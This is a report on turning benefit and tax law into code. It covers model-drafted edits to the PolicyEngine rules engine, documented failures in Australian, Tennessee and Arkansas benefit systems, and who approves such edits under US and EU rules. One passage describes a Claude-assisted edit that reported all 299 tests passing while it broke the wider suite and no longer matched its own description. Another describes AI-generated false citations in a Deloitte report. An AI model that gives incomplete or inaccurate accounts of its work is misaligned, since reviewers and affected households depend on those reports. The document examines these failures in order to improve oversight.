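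| None | $1,095.00 | $0 | $414.50 |

The result is right for a new recipient, but by the end of the cycle the code still shows $414.50 for a family that is due nothing. The edit came with 81 tests that ran every line it added. hua7450 disclosed the simplification and listed other rules left out, such as the 60-month lifetime limit. That list is more useful to a reviewer than the tests are. An agency couldn't accept the simplification in an engine that pays benefits. The saving provision in the invented benefit needs the same kind of history.

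In a later edit, *Fix Indiana TANF to pay the maximum benefit (IC 12-14-2-5)*, the same contributor (hua7450, 2026) found that the engine had been using the wrong one of two official amounts for Indiana's TANF payments. A family of two with no income should get $409 a month, but the code calculated $255. The $409 amount took effect on 1 July 2024 according to the statute and a 2024 notice from the state agency, but on 1 July 2025 according to the agency's current manual.

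The edit uses the manual's date and, like the manual, requires income to be "less than" the limit, where the statute has "not more than". It discloses both choices. The date changes the result for a family of two by $154 a month, or $1,848 over the disputed year. PolicyEngine's own instructions would favor the statute. The manual's date could still give better estimates of what families received if the agency started paying the new amount a year late, but somebody would have to check whether it did.

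The tests for this edit can't check the start date precisely. PolicyEngine accepts tests for a whole year or for January, but not for other months. Tests that expect $255 in January 2025 and $409 in January 2026 would both pass even if the increase began in October instead of July. A test of the 2025 total would catch the error.

hua7450 asked PavelMakarchuk to review the edit on 2 June 2026, and the correction was in a released version by 18 June.

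### An edit that a model reviewed

SNAP, the food benefit, requires many adults to work or train. PolicyEngine's code denied benefits to a whole household if one adult failed the requirement, although federal rules normally disqualify only that adult. Eight jurisdictions can disqualify the whole household for up to 180 days, but only when the head of the household fails. In April 2026, PavelMakarchuk proposed a one-line correction, drafted with Claude, in *Apply SNAP work-requirement disqualifications per-person (7 CFR 273.7(f)(1))*. The household would stay eligible if at least one member met the requirement or was exempt. The proposal left the exception for the eight jurisdictions to a later change.

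Further revisions also stopped counting disqualified adults in the household's size, which affects its benefit amount, and changed how the engine counts income from ineligible students and some noncitizens. The last revision came with a message reporting that all 299 SNAP tests passed.

hua7450 ran PolicyEngine's review command on the edit and posted the result, which listed nine faults to fix before anyone accepted it. The most serious affected household size. Many older tests don't record how many hours an adult works, and the engine reads a blank as zero. The new code therefore treated those adults as failing the requirement and removed them from their households, and part of the full test suite failed. In one new test, a household that should have had three members had none. Other findings were that the edit applied the wrong paragraph of the regulations to students' income and left out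 five kinds of income, including dividends and interest. Automated measurements showed that the tests ran 98% of the changed lines.

The reviewing model also flagged that the edit no longer matched its description, which still listed the income changes as work for later. Someone who read only the description would have expected a much smaller edit.

At least one of the nine findings looks like a false alarm. The model reported that some tests with yes-or-no answers allowed an error of 0.9 and so couldn't distinguish "yes" from "no". If the engine stores the answers as 1 and 0, as programs usually do, they differ by more than the allowed error, and the tests still work. The review was worth having, but a contributor who applied every finding automatically would make some needless changes, and nobody has measured how many real faults such reviews miss.

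### Corrections after release

Some errors reach users. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave people aged 65 and over a new deduction of up to $6,000 each. The deduction shrinks by 6% of income above $75,000, or above $150,000 for a couple. The law applies that reduction to each person's deduction, but PolicyEngine's code applied it once to a couple's combined deduction. PolicyEngine (2026) listed the correction in its release notes of 1 May 2026.

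For a couple who are both over 65 and have an income of $200,000, the reduction is 6% of $50,000, or $3,000. Each should keep a deduction of $3,000, for a total of $6,000. The old code subtracted the $3,000 only once from their combined $12,000, which left them with $9,000 and made their tax $660 too low at a 22% rate. Tests with a single person or with a couple whose income was below $150,000 would have passed.

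The same notes list corrections to child care subsidies in Connecticut, New Jersey and Virginia, where the code had wrongly counted children's earnings as family income. The same omission in three states suggests that a person or model copied a pattern from one encoding to the next, though three teams of people could each have made the same mistake. It's unclear from the notes whether people or models wrote the original code.

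By 18 June, PolicyEngine (2026) had released another 32 additions and 34 fixes. The additions included child care programs for 12 states. One fix stopped new Medicaid income limits in Virginia, added in the same set of releases, from applying before their effective date. Another stopped the code for a possible reform in Ohio from wiping out six unrelated tax credits.

These lists can't be turned into an error rate, because some of the fixes concern only the testing system and nobody has counted how many provisions were right the first time. PolicyEngine doesn't appear to publish the share of model-drafted edits that its reviewers reject or later correct, and no outside group seems to have audited those edits. In February 2026, PolicyEngine (2026) built a benchmark in which five models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 invented households, with and without access to its engine. It tests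 whether a model can calculate an amount correctly, which is a different skill from editing the engine.

The history is public, so a researcher could produce the missing figures. They could take 200 accepted edits labeled Claude Code, have a lawyer check each against the law, and record which faults the reviewers caught and which they missed. Comparing these edits with human-written ones would be harder, because contributors may give models the easier jobs.

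### State eligibility systems

State agencies now have larger changes to make. A new work requirement for Medicaid takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New Federal Requirements*, a page from Virginia's Medicaid agency, DMAS. The agency expects its estimates of who will be affected to change as more federal guidance arrives. States therefore have to prepare their code before all the rules are settled.

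Medicaid's work requirement resembles SNAP's, but code written for one can give wrong results for the other. *Coordinating Medicaid and SNAP Work Requirements to Streamline Determinations*, from the benefits policy think tank CBPP, explains some of the differences. Both programs exempt people who care for a child living in another household, but the child must be under 6 for SNAP and under 14 for Medicaid. Medicaid also requires the carer to be related to the child or to provide at least 80 hours of care a month. If a model reused SNAP's age limit for Medicaid, the code would wrongly apply the Medicaid requirement to someone caring for a ten-year-old niece. Raising the shared limit to 14 would correct that error but wrongly exempt the same person from SNAP's requirement.

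An unclear term in the new rule could affect far more people. The rule excludes some members of households that receive SNAP from the Medicaid requirement, but it leaves room for argument about who counts as a member of the household, so any state that encodes the exclusion has to choose a reading. *Comment on CMS 2454 IFC*, submitted to the federal government through the American Enterprise Institute, favors a narrow reading. It estimates that a broad one would exclude up to 1.8 million people who should be subject to the requirement, about 0.8 million of whom don't already meet it in a given month.

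Many government projects described as AI for benefits don't change the rules. Code for America, a nonprofit that works with state agencies, has partnered with Anthropic to develop tools for caseworkers. For a 2024 demonstration day, the contractor Nava built an assistant that gives program information to people helping others apply. Digital Government Hub's *Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge* reports that Nava found language models good at summarizing text but "not ideal for implementing strict formulas". Models have since become much better at formulas. In PolicyEngine's entry in the challenge, the engine did the calculations and a model explained the results in plain language.

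A caseworker may notice an assistant's wrong answer, but a wrong edit to the rules engine also affects households whose cases no caseworker looks at. A good record at answering questions is therefore weak evidence that a tool can edit rules safely. Before buying such a tool, an agency should find out whether the model can change the code that decides payments.

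## Failures in deployed benefit systems

Courts, ombudsmen and public inquiries have produced the most detailed accounts of live benefit systems that broke the law, because they can make an agency hand over its emails and explain its decisions. People, not language models, designed all of the systems described here. The accounts show how each error got past the people responsible and how long it lasted. They don't show how common such errors are, since courts and inquiries mostly hear about errors that deprived people of money or care, and households that receive too much seldom complain.

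### A one-word amendment in Australia

Australians who receive income support while looking for work must complete set tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalized those who repeatedly fail to do so. Someone with enough failures enters its Penalty Zone, where the first further failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment. The person must then wait four weeks and reapply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the rules. Another agency, Services Australia, decides on the penalties, using software that automates much of the process.

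Until April 2022, the law said that an official who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure "must" cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". As the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officials now also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

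```
# the law until April 2022
if third_failure and not reasonable_excuse:
    cancel the payment

# the law since April 2022
if third_failure and not reasonable_excuse:
    ask an official whether to cancel the payment
```

After the law changed, the software kept following the old rule. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, and officials never considered the second question. In the earlier classification of departures, this is a discretion turned into a fixed rule, although no edit to the code caused it.

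The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of people using the main employment service. By December 2025, the department had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, averaging about A$1,440 each. The Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses the agencies had caused.

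Services Australia nearly caught the problem before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021, the department sent it a draft and wrote that replacing "must" would add flexibility without changing how anything worked for now. Services Australia asked for more detail and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met within days, after which the department repeated that the bill was meant to support existing practice. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

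The department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. The department later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions, although the software had been cancelling payments automatically since 2018.

The agencies' routine checks didn't find the error either. The department tested its software against its own business rules, which nobody had changed. Services Australia checked whether the law supported its decisions, but its staff believed it did. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the amendment, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman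 concluded that the department should have acted on the draft.

Cancellations under this provision have not resumed. According to Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, they will stay paused until officials make the decisions themselves, which the department expects in early 2027. It will then have taken almost five years to bring the system into line with a one-word amendment.

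A language model could easily have repeated the agencies' mistake. A careful model would have read the notes on the bill, where the government wrote that the agencies did not expect to change their processes. An agency that requests edits only when it thinks the code needs them would not have asked the model for one. It would be safer to have someone compare every amended section with the code, including sections thought to need no edit.

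### A two-day error in the same system

The department found five other faults in this software between 2020 and 2024. The first two kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. The fixes for those two caused a third, which kept people in the Penalty Zone after the department had withdrawn one of their recorded failures. This third fault led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people before a routine check found it in February 2024. A regression test that included a withdrawn failure would probably have caught it.

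The fifth fault made the software cancel suspended payments two days early. When the system suspends someone's payment, it sends them a notice explaining what they have to do to restore it. The law allows four weeks from that notice before the payment can be cancelled, but the software counted from the earlier notice of the original failure. For example, a job seeker might receive the first notice on 1 March and the second on 3 March. The software would cancel the payment on 29 March instead of 31 March, so someone who got in touch on 30 March would be too late.

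This error probably affected far more people than the missing discretion did. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers decisions going back to 7 December 2020. In discussing these cancellations, the Ombudsman cites a Guardian article that put the number of people affected at more than 300,000. Many of them might have lost their payments anyway because they would not have got in touch during the extra two days, so the number who lost money because of the error could be much smaller.

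The deadline is a simple rule that needs no judgment, but it had a large effect because it applied to so many people. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the system suspended payments to about 30% of the people under the scheme in the last quarter of 2024. When an agency decides how much to check an edit, the number of people the provision covers may matter more than how difficult the provision looks.

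The department had hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to find out whether the software matched the law and the department's policy. According to the Ombudsman's summary of the review, Deloitte found that it did not and that repeated changes had produced unexpected effects, and said it could not vouch for the system's decisions.

On 26 October 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed cancelling payments to people who missed the four-week deadline. Welfare groups had urged the government not to, arguing that legal problems remained and the safeguards were inadequate, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

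### The wrong Medicaid category in Tennessee

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, covers about 1.7 million people. People can qualify through dozens of categories, each with its own rules on income and circumstances. Someone who no longer qualifies in one category may still qualify in another, so TennCare has to consider every category before it ends a person's coverage. In the spring of 2019, it launched a new system that could make these decisions without a caseworker. Deloitte built the system, and TennCare's director of member services had the final say on its design.

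Five years later, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), that the system had not reliably considered every category. The ruling describes several failures, mostly affecting people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled.

Two of the categories for former SSI recipients are easy to confuse. The Disabled Adult Child category covers people who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI because of Social Security benefits based on a parent's work. TennCare ignores their Social Security income. The Pickle category covers other people who lost SSI, and for them TennCare ignores only the cost-of-living increases they have received since then.

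The difference between the Disabled Adult Child and Pickle categories can decide whether someone has health coverage. Suppose a disabled woman receives $1,500 a month in Social Security, including $200 in cost-of-living increases, and the income limit is $800. As a Disabled Adult Child, she has no countable income and qualifies. In the Pickle category, her countable income is $1,300, so she doesn't qualify.

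Michael Hill belonged in the first category. When TennCare moved his records to the new system in January 2019, the conversion put him in the Pickle category. The system correctly applied the Pickle rule, found that his income was too high and began ending his coverage. The same thing happened to Kerry Vaughn. She appealed in May 2019 and kept her coverage while she waited, but TennCare didn't put her in the right category until April 2020.

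The system was also missing facts. TennCare receives data from the Social Security Administration showing who may be a Disabled Adult Child or an eligible widow or widower, but it did not load these indicators properly until April 2023. Caseworkers were supposed to look for them by hand and often didn't. Even after the repair, a worker failed to find Patrick Guyton's indicator in the usual place and concluded that he was not a Disabled Adult Child. TennCare also overlooked a form on which his mother had explained that he was.

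Another error came from the data conversion, not the eligibility rules. The old system had given DiJuana Davis's family the same case number as another family, and the conversion merged the two families' cases. TennCare sent the Davises' mail to the wrong address, received no reply and ended coverage for her and her five children in August 2019. She had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved.

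TennCare argued that its rules checked every category in order, and that any wrong decisions came from bad data, worker mistakes or other defects. The judge rejected this, holding that TennCare was responsible for its data and its workers as well as its rules. He found that TennCare had violated federal disability law, because the categories it failed to consider were for disabled people. He also found that it had been slow to fix problems it knew about.

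A tester who looked only at the rules might have agreed with TennCare, because the system gives the right answer when a test case states that a person is a Disabled Adult Child. The error was in how facts reached the rules, so a proof that the rules match the statute would not have exposed the missing indicators either.

An edit that needs a new fact creates the same risk. The correct edit to the invented benefit depends on whether a household was receiving the benefit on 30 September. If another system is supposed to supply that fact but doesn't, and the engine treats a blank as "no", every current recipient with an income between the two limits loses the benefit. The code would be correct and pass all its tests. Before releasing such an edit, an agency should check that the engine receives the new fact for real households.

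Enrollees and their lawyers uncovered most of these errors through appeals. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ending or renewing coverage and resolved 84% of them in the person's favor without a hearing. The software wasn't necessarily wrong in all of those cases, since someone could also win by sending in a missing document. But an agency with so many successful appeals should examine a sample to find out why.

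TennCare's letters made errors harder to find. In them, TennCare told people that it had considered them for different kinds of coverage, but it did not list the categories. Until December 2022, the only rule the letters cited was a 95-page set of regulations. Someone in Hill's position could not have learned from such a letter that the system had put him in the wrong category.

The ruling gives no count of the people who lost coverage because of these defects, though the plaintiffs alleged that thousands had lost coverage because of TennCare's practices as a whole. The indicators were missing for about four years, but a federal pandemic measure stopped most terminations for three of those years, which must have limited the damage.

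### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people on Medicaid would receive. Nurses had previously set the hours using an assessment and their own judgment. The algorithm used the answers from the assessment to place each person in a group, which determined their hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care a week, although their condition had not improved.

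Several home-care recipients sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that protected their hours of care. It agreed that the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgment. A lower court struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm in 2018.

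The lawsuits also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The Verge reported in 2018 that the error had affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. Test cases for each condition in the assessment could have exposed this mistake but not the lack of notice, because the software could have followed the new rule perfectly even though the state had not adopted it properly.

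If a model makes a vague provision more precise by replacing a caseworker's judgment with a numerical threshold, the threshold may legally be a new rule that the agency has to announce before anyone can apply it.

### Rebuilding French housing benefit

In each case, the error was already affecting people when someone noticed it. Merigoux's team found the mistyped €459 and the missing table in the French housing order by writing a new version of the calculation from the legal text.

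Those errors were in the law's published text, so it is hard to say which version is wrong. If the program that pays the benefit was using €59.47, it departed from the order but paid what the government intended. If it was using €459, it followed the order, including its typing error. Running both versions on the same households would reveal a difference in the first case, and a lawyer would have to decide which amount to keep.

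A new version of the calculation can't expose every kind of failure. It would have revealed the error in the Australian deadline if the researchers had read the section carefully and the comparison had included people whose two notices had different dates. But the researchers work from the law and supply the facts themselves, so they would not have noticed that Tennessee's indicators were missing.

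### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a different kind of failure because the software did what the government wanted. To find people who had been paid too much income support, the scheme compared the income they had reported with their annual income in tax records. The law based each fortnight's payment on income in that fortnight, but the scheme averaged the annual figure across the year and demanded repayment from people if the average was higher than the income they had reported.

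The invented benefit, which is based on monthly income, shows why averaging annual income goes wrong. Suppose someone earns $3,000 a month from January to June and doesn't claim. They then lose their job and correctly receive the full $600 a month from July to December, for a total of $3,600. Their annual income of $18,000 averages $1,500 a month, and at that income the benefit would be only $300 a month. The averaging method would therefore calculate that they owe $1,800 for those six months.

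In 2019, the government conceded in a test case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt calculated this way was not valid. A federal judge approved a class action settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

Comparing the code with the instruction would have revealed no error, because the code averaged income as officials had asked. A tester working from the instruction would also have averaged income to calculate the expected answers. A tester working from the statute could have written a simple metamorphic relation that the averaging code fails: changing what a person earns in months when they aren't claiming must not change what they were due in the other months.

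A failed test probably would not have stopped Robodebt. The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, and the government went ahead anyway. A model that flagged the same conflict would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the scheme had been willing to listen. The commission also blamed the removal of people from the process, in a passage that the Ombudsman quotes in its first report on the compliance scheme. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but they had usually looked into a case before claiming a debt.

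### Which checks could have caught the errors

| Case | What went wrong | How it came to light | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, cancelled payments | No step for a new discretion | Outside lawyers working on another matter | Tests written from the amended section |
| Australia, four-week deadline | Counted from the wrong notice | The department, nearly four years later | A test with two different notice dates |
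| Tennessee | Wrong categories and missing facts | Appeals and a class action | Comparing records before and after the move |
| Arkansas, cerebral palsy | Software mishandled a condition | Lawsuits | A test for each condition |
| Arkansas, use of the algorithm | No proper public notice | Lawsuits | Legal review of how the state adopted the rule |
| France, housing order | Wrong amount in the official text | Researchers encoding the law | A second person checking each amount |
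| Robodebt | Unlawful instruction | Legal challenges | Tests written from the statute |

The suggestions in the last column benefit from hindsight. An agency that doesn't know where the error is would have to test every deadline and condition. The deadline test also works only if somebody thinks to give the two notices different dates.

Reviewing edits would not have caught the Australian discretion error, because there was no edit to review. Regression tests would have made things worse. A test that expected a third unexcused failure to cancel the payment would have passed while the error lasted, and would have failed if someone had corrected the software.

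A lawyer who read only the new section could have found the problem by writing two test cases, each about a job seeker with three failures and no excuse. In one, an official decides to cancel the payment, and in the other, the official decides not to. The tester could not have run the second case, because the software had nowhere to enter the official's decision. The lawyer would have needed to write the cases before reading the government's notes, because everyone else had concluded from them that nothing had to change.

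In Tennessee, the best check would have been to compare everyone's category before and after the move. Moving a record between systems should not change anyone's entitlement, so any change of category would have needed an explanation. This could have caught the errors in Hill's and Vaughn's records, provided the old system had their categories right. A search for families who shared a case number but not an address might also have found the Davises before TennCare ended their coverage, and neither check requires anyone to work out who is eligible.

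When a test catches an error before release, there is usually no lawsuit or inquiry, so nobody hears about it. These cases are therefore not evidence that such testing rarely works. They do show that an agency can have several layers of checks that all rely on the same mistaken belief, as both Australian agencies did.

### A language model in the Australian review

Deloitte used a language model in its later review of the Australian system, but the model didn't write any of the rules. The department agreed to let Deloitte use AI tools to help analyze the system's code. Deloitte also used generative AI to fill in citations and summarize a court case.

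In August 2025, a journalist told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that Deloitte's report cited books and an article that didn't seem to exist. A welfare academic had noticed the problem. The department's *Documents released under FOI* include a letter saying Deloitte had confirmed that the AI tools had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte corrected the citations, along with mistakes in its summary of the Amato case, and said its findings had not changed. The department asked it to return the final payment of A$97,587.

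False citations are weak evidence about whether the model analyzed the code correctly, but they resemble the false page reference in PolicyEngine's update of the federal tax figures. In both cases, someone who knew the source or looked it up could find the error quickly.

Correcting the citations didn't remove every mistake. Deloitte's revised statement says that the system suspended the payments of about 194,670 people in the last three months of 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". That average divides the total by four instead of three, and the correct figure is about 64,890. It is unclear whether a person or a model made the error, but someone checking only the citations would have had no reason to redo the division.

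## Who approves a proposed edit

In Australia, policy staff and lawyers each relied on the other to check whether the software could follow the amended law. An agency can prevent this by naming an approver who has a duty to check. The meaning of the approver's signature depends on whether the code itself has legal force.

### Whether the code is law

In July 2026, the OECD published a consultation on Law as Code, its term for executable versions of the law in force that a state authorizes and shares with agencies, courts and software makers. The legal text stays binding under this approach, and the code doesn't change the law or affect its interpretation. Provisions that call for judgment stay visible instead of silently becoming fixed rules. The approver certifies the code as a translation of the legal text, and a claimant who gets the wrong amount can rely on that text.

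A legislature could instead enact the code itself, so the code would be the law and the two could never differ. Before voting, legislators would have to settle questions such as whether "lives alone" applies to disabled people or only to the over-65s. This would extend an existing practice, since some statutes already contain formulas, including the one that sets German income tax rates.

But every bug would become law too. If the legislature had enacted the faulty edit to the invented benefit, the 4,000 current recipients who lost their payments would have no claim, and only another act could help them. Few legislators could read what they were voting on. The law's meaning would also depend on how a programming language rounds numbers and adds months to dates. And no code can determine what "hardship" means.

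A compromise is to make both versions official. Digital Government Hub imagines people reviewing the legislation, its logic in plain language and the code together, knowing all three are official. Similarly, the English and French versions of Canada's federal statutes have equal authority, and judges look for a meaning they share. But if the statute gives a household $180 and the code gives it nothing, the two have no shared meaning. Someone has to decide beforehand which version prevails, and for now the text is the better choice because courts can interpret it and more people can read it.

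Even when the legal text is binding, a household receives the amount the code calculates until someone successfully objects. A shared official encoding would also spread any error to every system that used it, and agencies would have fewer independent engines to check their own against. Approving an edit to a shared encoding therefore needs more care than approving an edit to one agency's private code.

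### When an edit makes policy

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule can bind anyone. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers bypass this procedure when they change a rule while translating it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron thinks it shouldn't matter whether anyone intended to make a new rule. A federal appeals court once held that a supposedly flexible policy was a binding rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. Software is even more consistent, because it follows its code every time.

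The main objection is that agencies may explain existing law without inviting comments, and much of an encoder's work is this kind of explanation. Citron accepts that no agency could write a formal rule for every interpretation. She would require an agency to invite comments when a reading goes beyond what the existing rule supports. She cites *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), in which a court struck down a requirement for an eight-foot fence because the agency had chosen the height arbitrarily instead of deriving it from its regulation. A model that replaces "hardship" with "income below $900" likewise adds a number that isn't derived from the rule.

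Citron wrote that an agency usually needs to invite comments when it substantially changes its interpretation of a rule. The Supreme Court has since held, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), that a federal agency can change its interpretation without inviting comments. State procedural laws govern much of the administration of SNAP and Medicaid, so an agency's lawyers have to check their state's law.

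If the law is clear, an agency can correct a bug without making a new rule. Colorado's system applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, and Citron notes that removing such an error only restores existing policy. But an edit labeled as a bug fix may really be a choice between two defensible readings of the law, so the approver shouldn't rely on the label.

*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) proposes a narrower test for when a software change needs the procedure. The test is met when officials are required to use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, the system's design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them, and that design shapes the official record that courts see. The clearest example is a tool that US immigration officers used in assessing whether to detain someone. The agency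 removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

Talbert's test would cover an edit that stopped officials from waiving the invented benefit's income limit, but not most annual updates. An approver should also ask whether the statute requires the change, because an agency that removes an option on the legislature's orders isn't making its own policy.

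The cost of programming can shape policy before anyone writes code. Citron reports that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate. Language models could reduce this pressure by making complicated rules cheaper to encode. But *The Automated Administrative State* points out that agencies hold delegated power because they are supposed to respond expertly to changing conditions. An agency whose approvers can't explain an edit has a weaker claim to that power.

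### What US agencies have to do

USDA's testing and pilot requirements for state SNAP systems cover new systems and major changes, so they don't apply to most edits to a rule. Medicaid relies more on funding, with the federal government paying 90% of the cost of building an eligibility system if it has approved the plans. Neither arrangement requires a federal official to approve each edit.

Federal agencies have a further set of duties. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, told them how to manage "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or access to services. It presumes that AI used to decide continued eligibility for benefits is high-impact. By April 2026, agencies had to document the following safeguards for such AI or stop using it:

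- testing before release and monitoring afterwards;
- an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review;
- a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- training and human oversight;
- a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements in writing, and small pilots are exempt. The memo binds federal agencies but not the states, which run SNAP and Medicaid.

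It is unclear whether these rules cover a model that only drafts edits. OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which would exclude a conventional rules engine. The drafting model is clearly AI, but an official approves the code it writes before that code is used to decide anyone's benefits. But every later decision depends on the code, and OMB says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The case for applying the rules seems stronger the more the approver relies on the model. An agency that wants to treat a use as low-impact when it falls in a category presumed to be high-impact must document its reasons and publish a summary.

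### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. In 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

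The postponed duties include human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's output, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop the system. Involving a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system, much like a rules engine, that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, and recommends a decision to a case handler.

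But the Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) concludes that rule-based systems written by people fall outside the Act, however complex or risky they are. Its example is a program that decides asylum cases by applying human-defined rules. It also cites a scholar who would include complex rule-based systems, since they can be as hard to understand as other AI.

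If a model drafted some of the engine's rules, those rules weren't written "solely" by people. The Commission's guidelines on the definition also allow for inference during development, as the National Law Review explains. A decision tree learned from past cases is still AI after training ends, even though its rules no longer change. By the same reasoning, an engine with model-drafted rules could be AI.

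The opposing argument is that drafting a rule differs from defining it. An official who compares a model's draft with the statute, corrects it and adopts it has defined the rule, much as a minister makes a regulation that a civil servant wrote. The engine then applies the rule as it would if a person had typed it. Otherwise, two identical programs could have different legal status because of who wrote them.

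Other parts of the law are mixed on whether rule-based systems count as AI. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* says the guidelines count some systems that reason from predefined rules and facts as AI. The European Union also included expert and knowledge-based systems in a new list of AI technologies, but that list sorts systems that already count as AI, so it doesn't establish that every expert system does. The law firm blog Data Protection Report criticized the guidelines for repeating and magnifying the recital's contradictions.

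In its guidelines, which aren't binding, the European Commission says not to apply the definition mechanically. No court appears to have ruled on an engine with model-drafted rules. Such an engine probably stays outside the Act if people checked and adopted each rule. If they approved the drafts without reading them, the agency will find it hard to argue that people defined the rules.

The drafting model might not be high-risk either, because it doesn't evaluate any particular person. The Commission gives the example of AI that helps design life insurance products, which it doesn't class as high-risk even though the design may determine the prices people are offered. AI that drafts benefit rules could be treated the same way. A model could then write rules for thousands of households without either the model or the engine counting as high-risk. An engine that only calculates tax seems to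 be outside the provision on benefits.

An agency could avoid the uncertainty by treating any engine with model-drafted rules as high-risk. This would add some paperwork, but the agency needs most of the testing and documentation anyway.

### Possible approvers

The law leaves agencies a lot of freedom to choose who approves an edit. The ratings in the table are rough judgments and would vary between agencies.

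| Approver | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Answerable to the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy owner | Knows the program well | Low | Days | Through the agency's head or minister |
| Agency lawyers | Know the law well, seldom the code | Moderate | Days to weeks | Indirectly |
| Legislative drafters | Know the text well, seldom the program | High | Slow after enactment | Through the legislature |
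| Independent auditor | Depends on the staff | High | Weeks to months | Through published reports |
| Open public review | Uneven | High | Weeks | Directly, to those who take part |
| Automatic approval | Limited to its checks | Depends on who wrote the checks | Minutes | Only through the official who allowed it |

The policy owner, the official in charge of a benefit or tax, knows which cases cause trouble and has to answer for the results. OMB encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a system's results accept its risks. But policy owners also have deadlines and savings targets, and in Robodebt the government wanted the unlawful calculation. Requiring a lawyer's signature as well would reduce the risk of approving an unlawful edit, provided the policy owner can't overrule the lawyer's refusal without leaving a record.

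Agency lawyers are best placed to say which reading of the law a court would accept. Most can't check code reliably, as shown by the students who were ready to certify a faulty Catala program. But they can work out expected payments and choose between readings without looking at code. They work for the same agency as the policy owner, so they aren't fully independent, but they have professional duties of their own.

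Drafters can explain why they included a saving provision and what it was meant to do. But once the legislature passes the text, courts decide what it means, and a drafter's recollection shouldn't settle the question. Drafters could help more while the text is still a bill. If encoding the bill with a model reveals two possible meanings, the drafters can fix the wording before anyone has to approve code.

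It makes more sense for an outside auditor to check a sample of edits after release and keep the withheld tests than to approve edits in advance. The auditor has no deadline to meet or policy to defend, but if it approved edits, it would later be auditing its own decisions, and every urgent change would have to wait. Citron similarly proposes that independent policy experts write test scenarios and that agencies run them every time a policy changes. She suggests that agencies consider keeping the details confidential so that vendors can't build software just to pass.

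Public review lets people who may lose money comment. Citron suggests boards where interested groups and the public could comment on a system's design and tests. Denver already had a welfare reform board that included benefit recipients. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Ozer and Hirsch want public involvement earlier, when a state is deciding whether to use AI at all.

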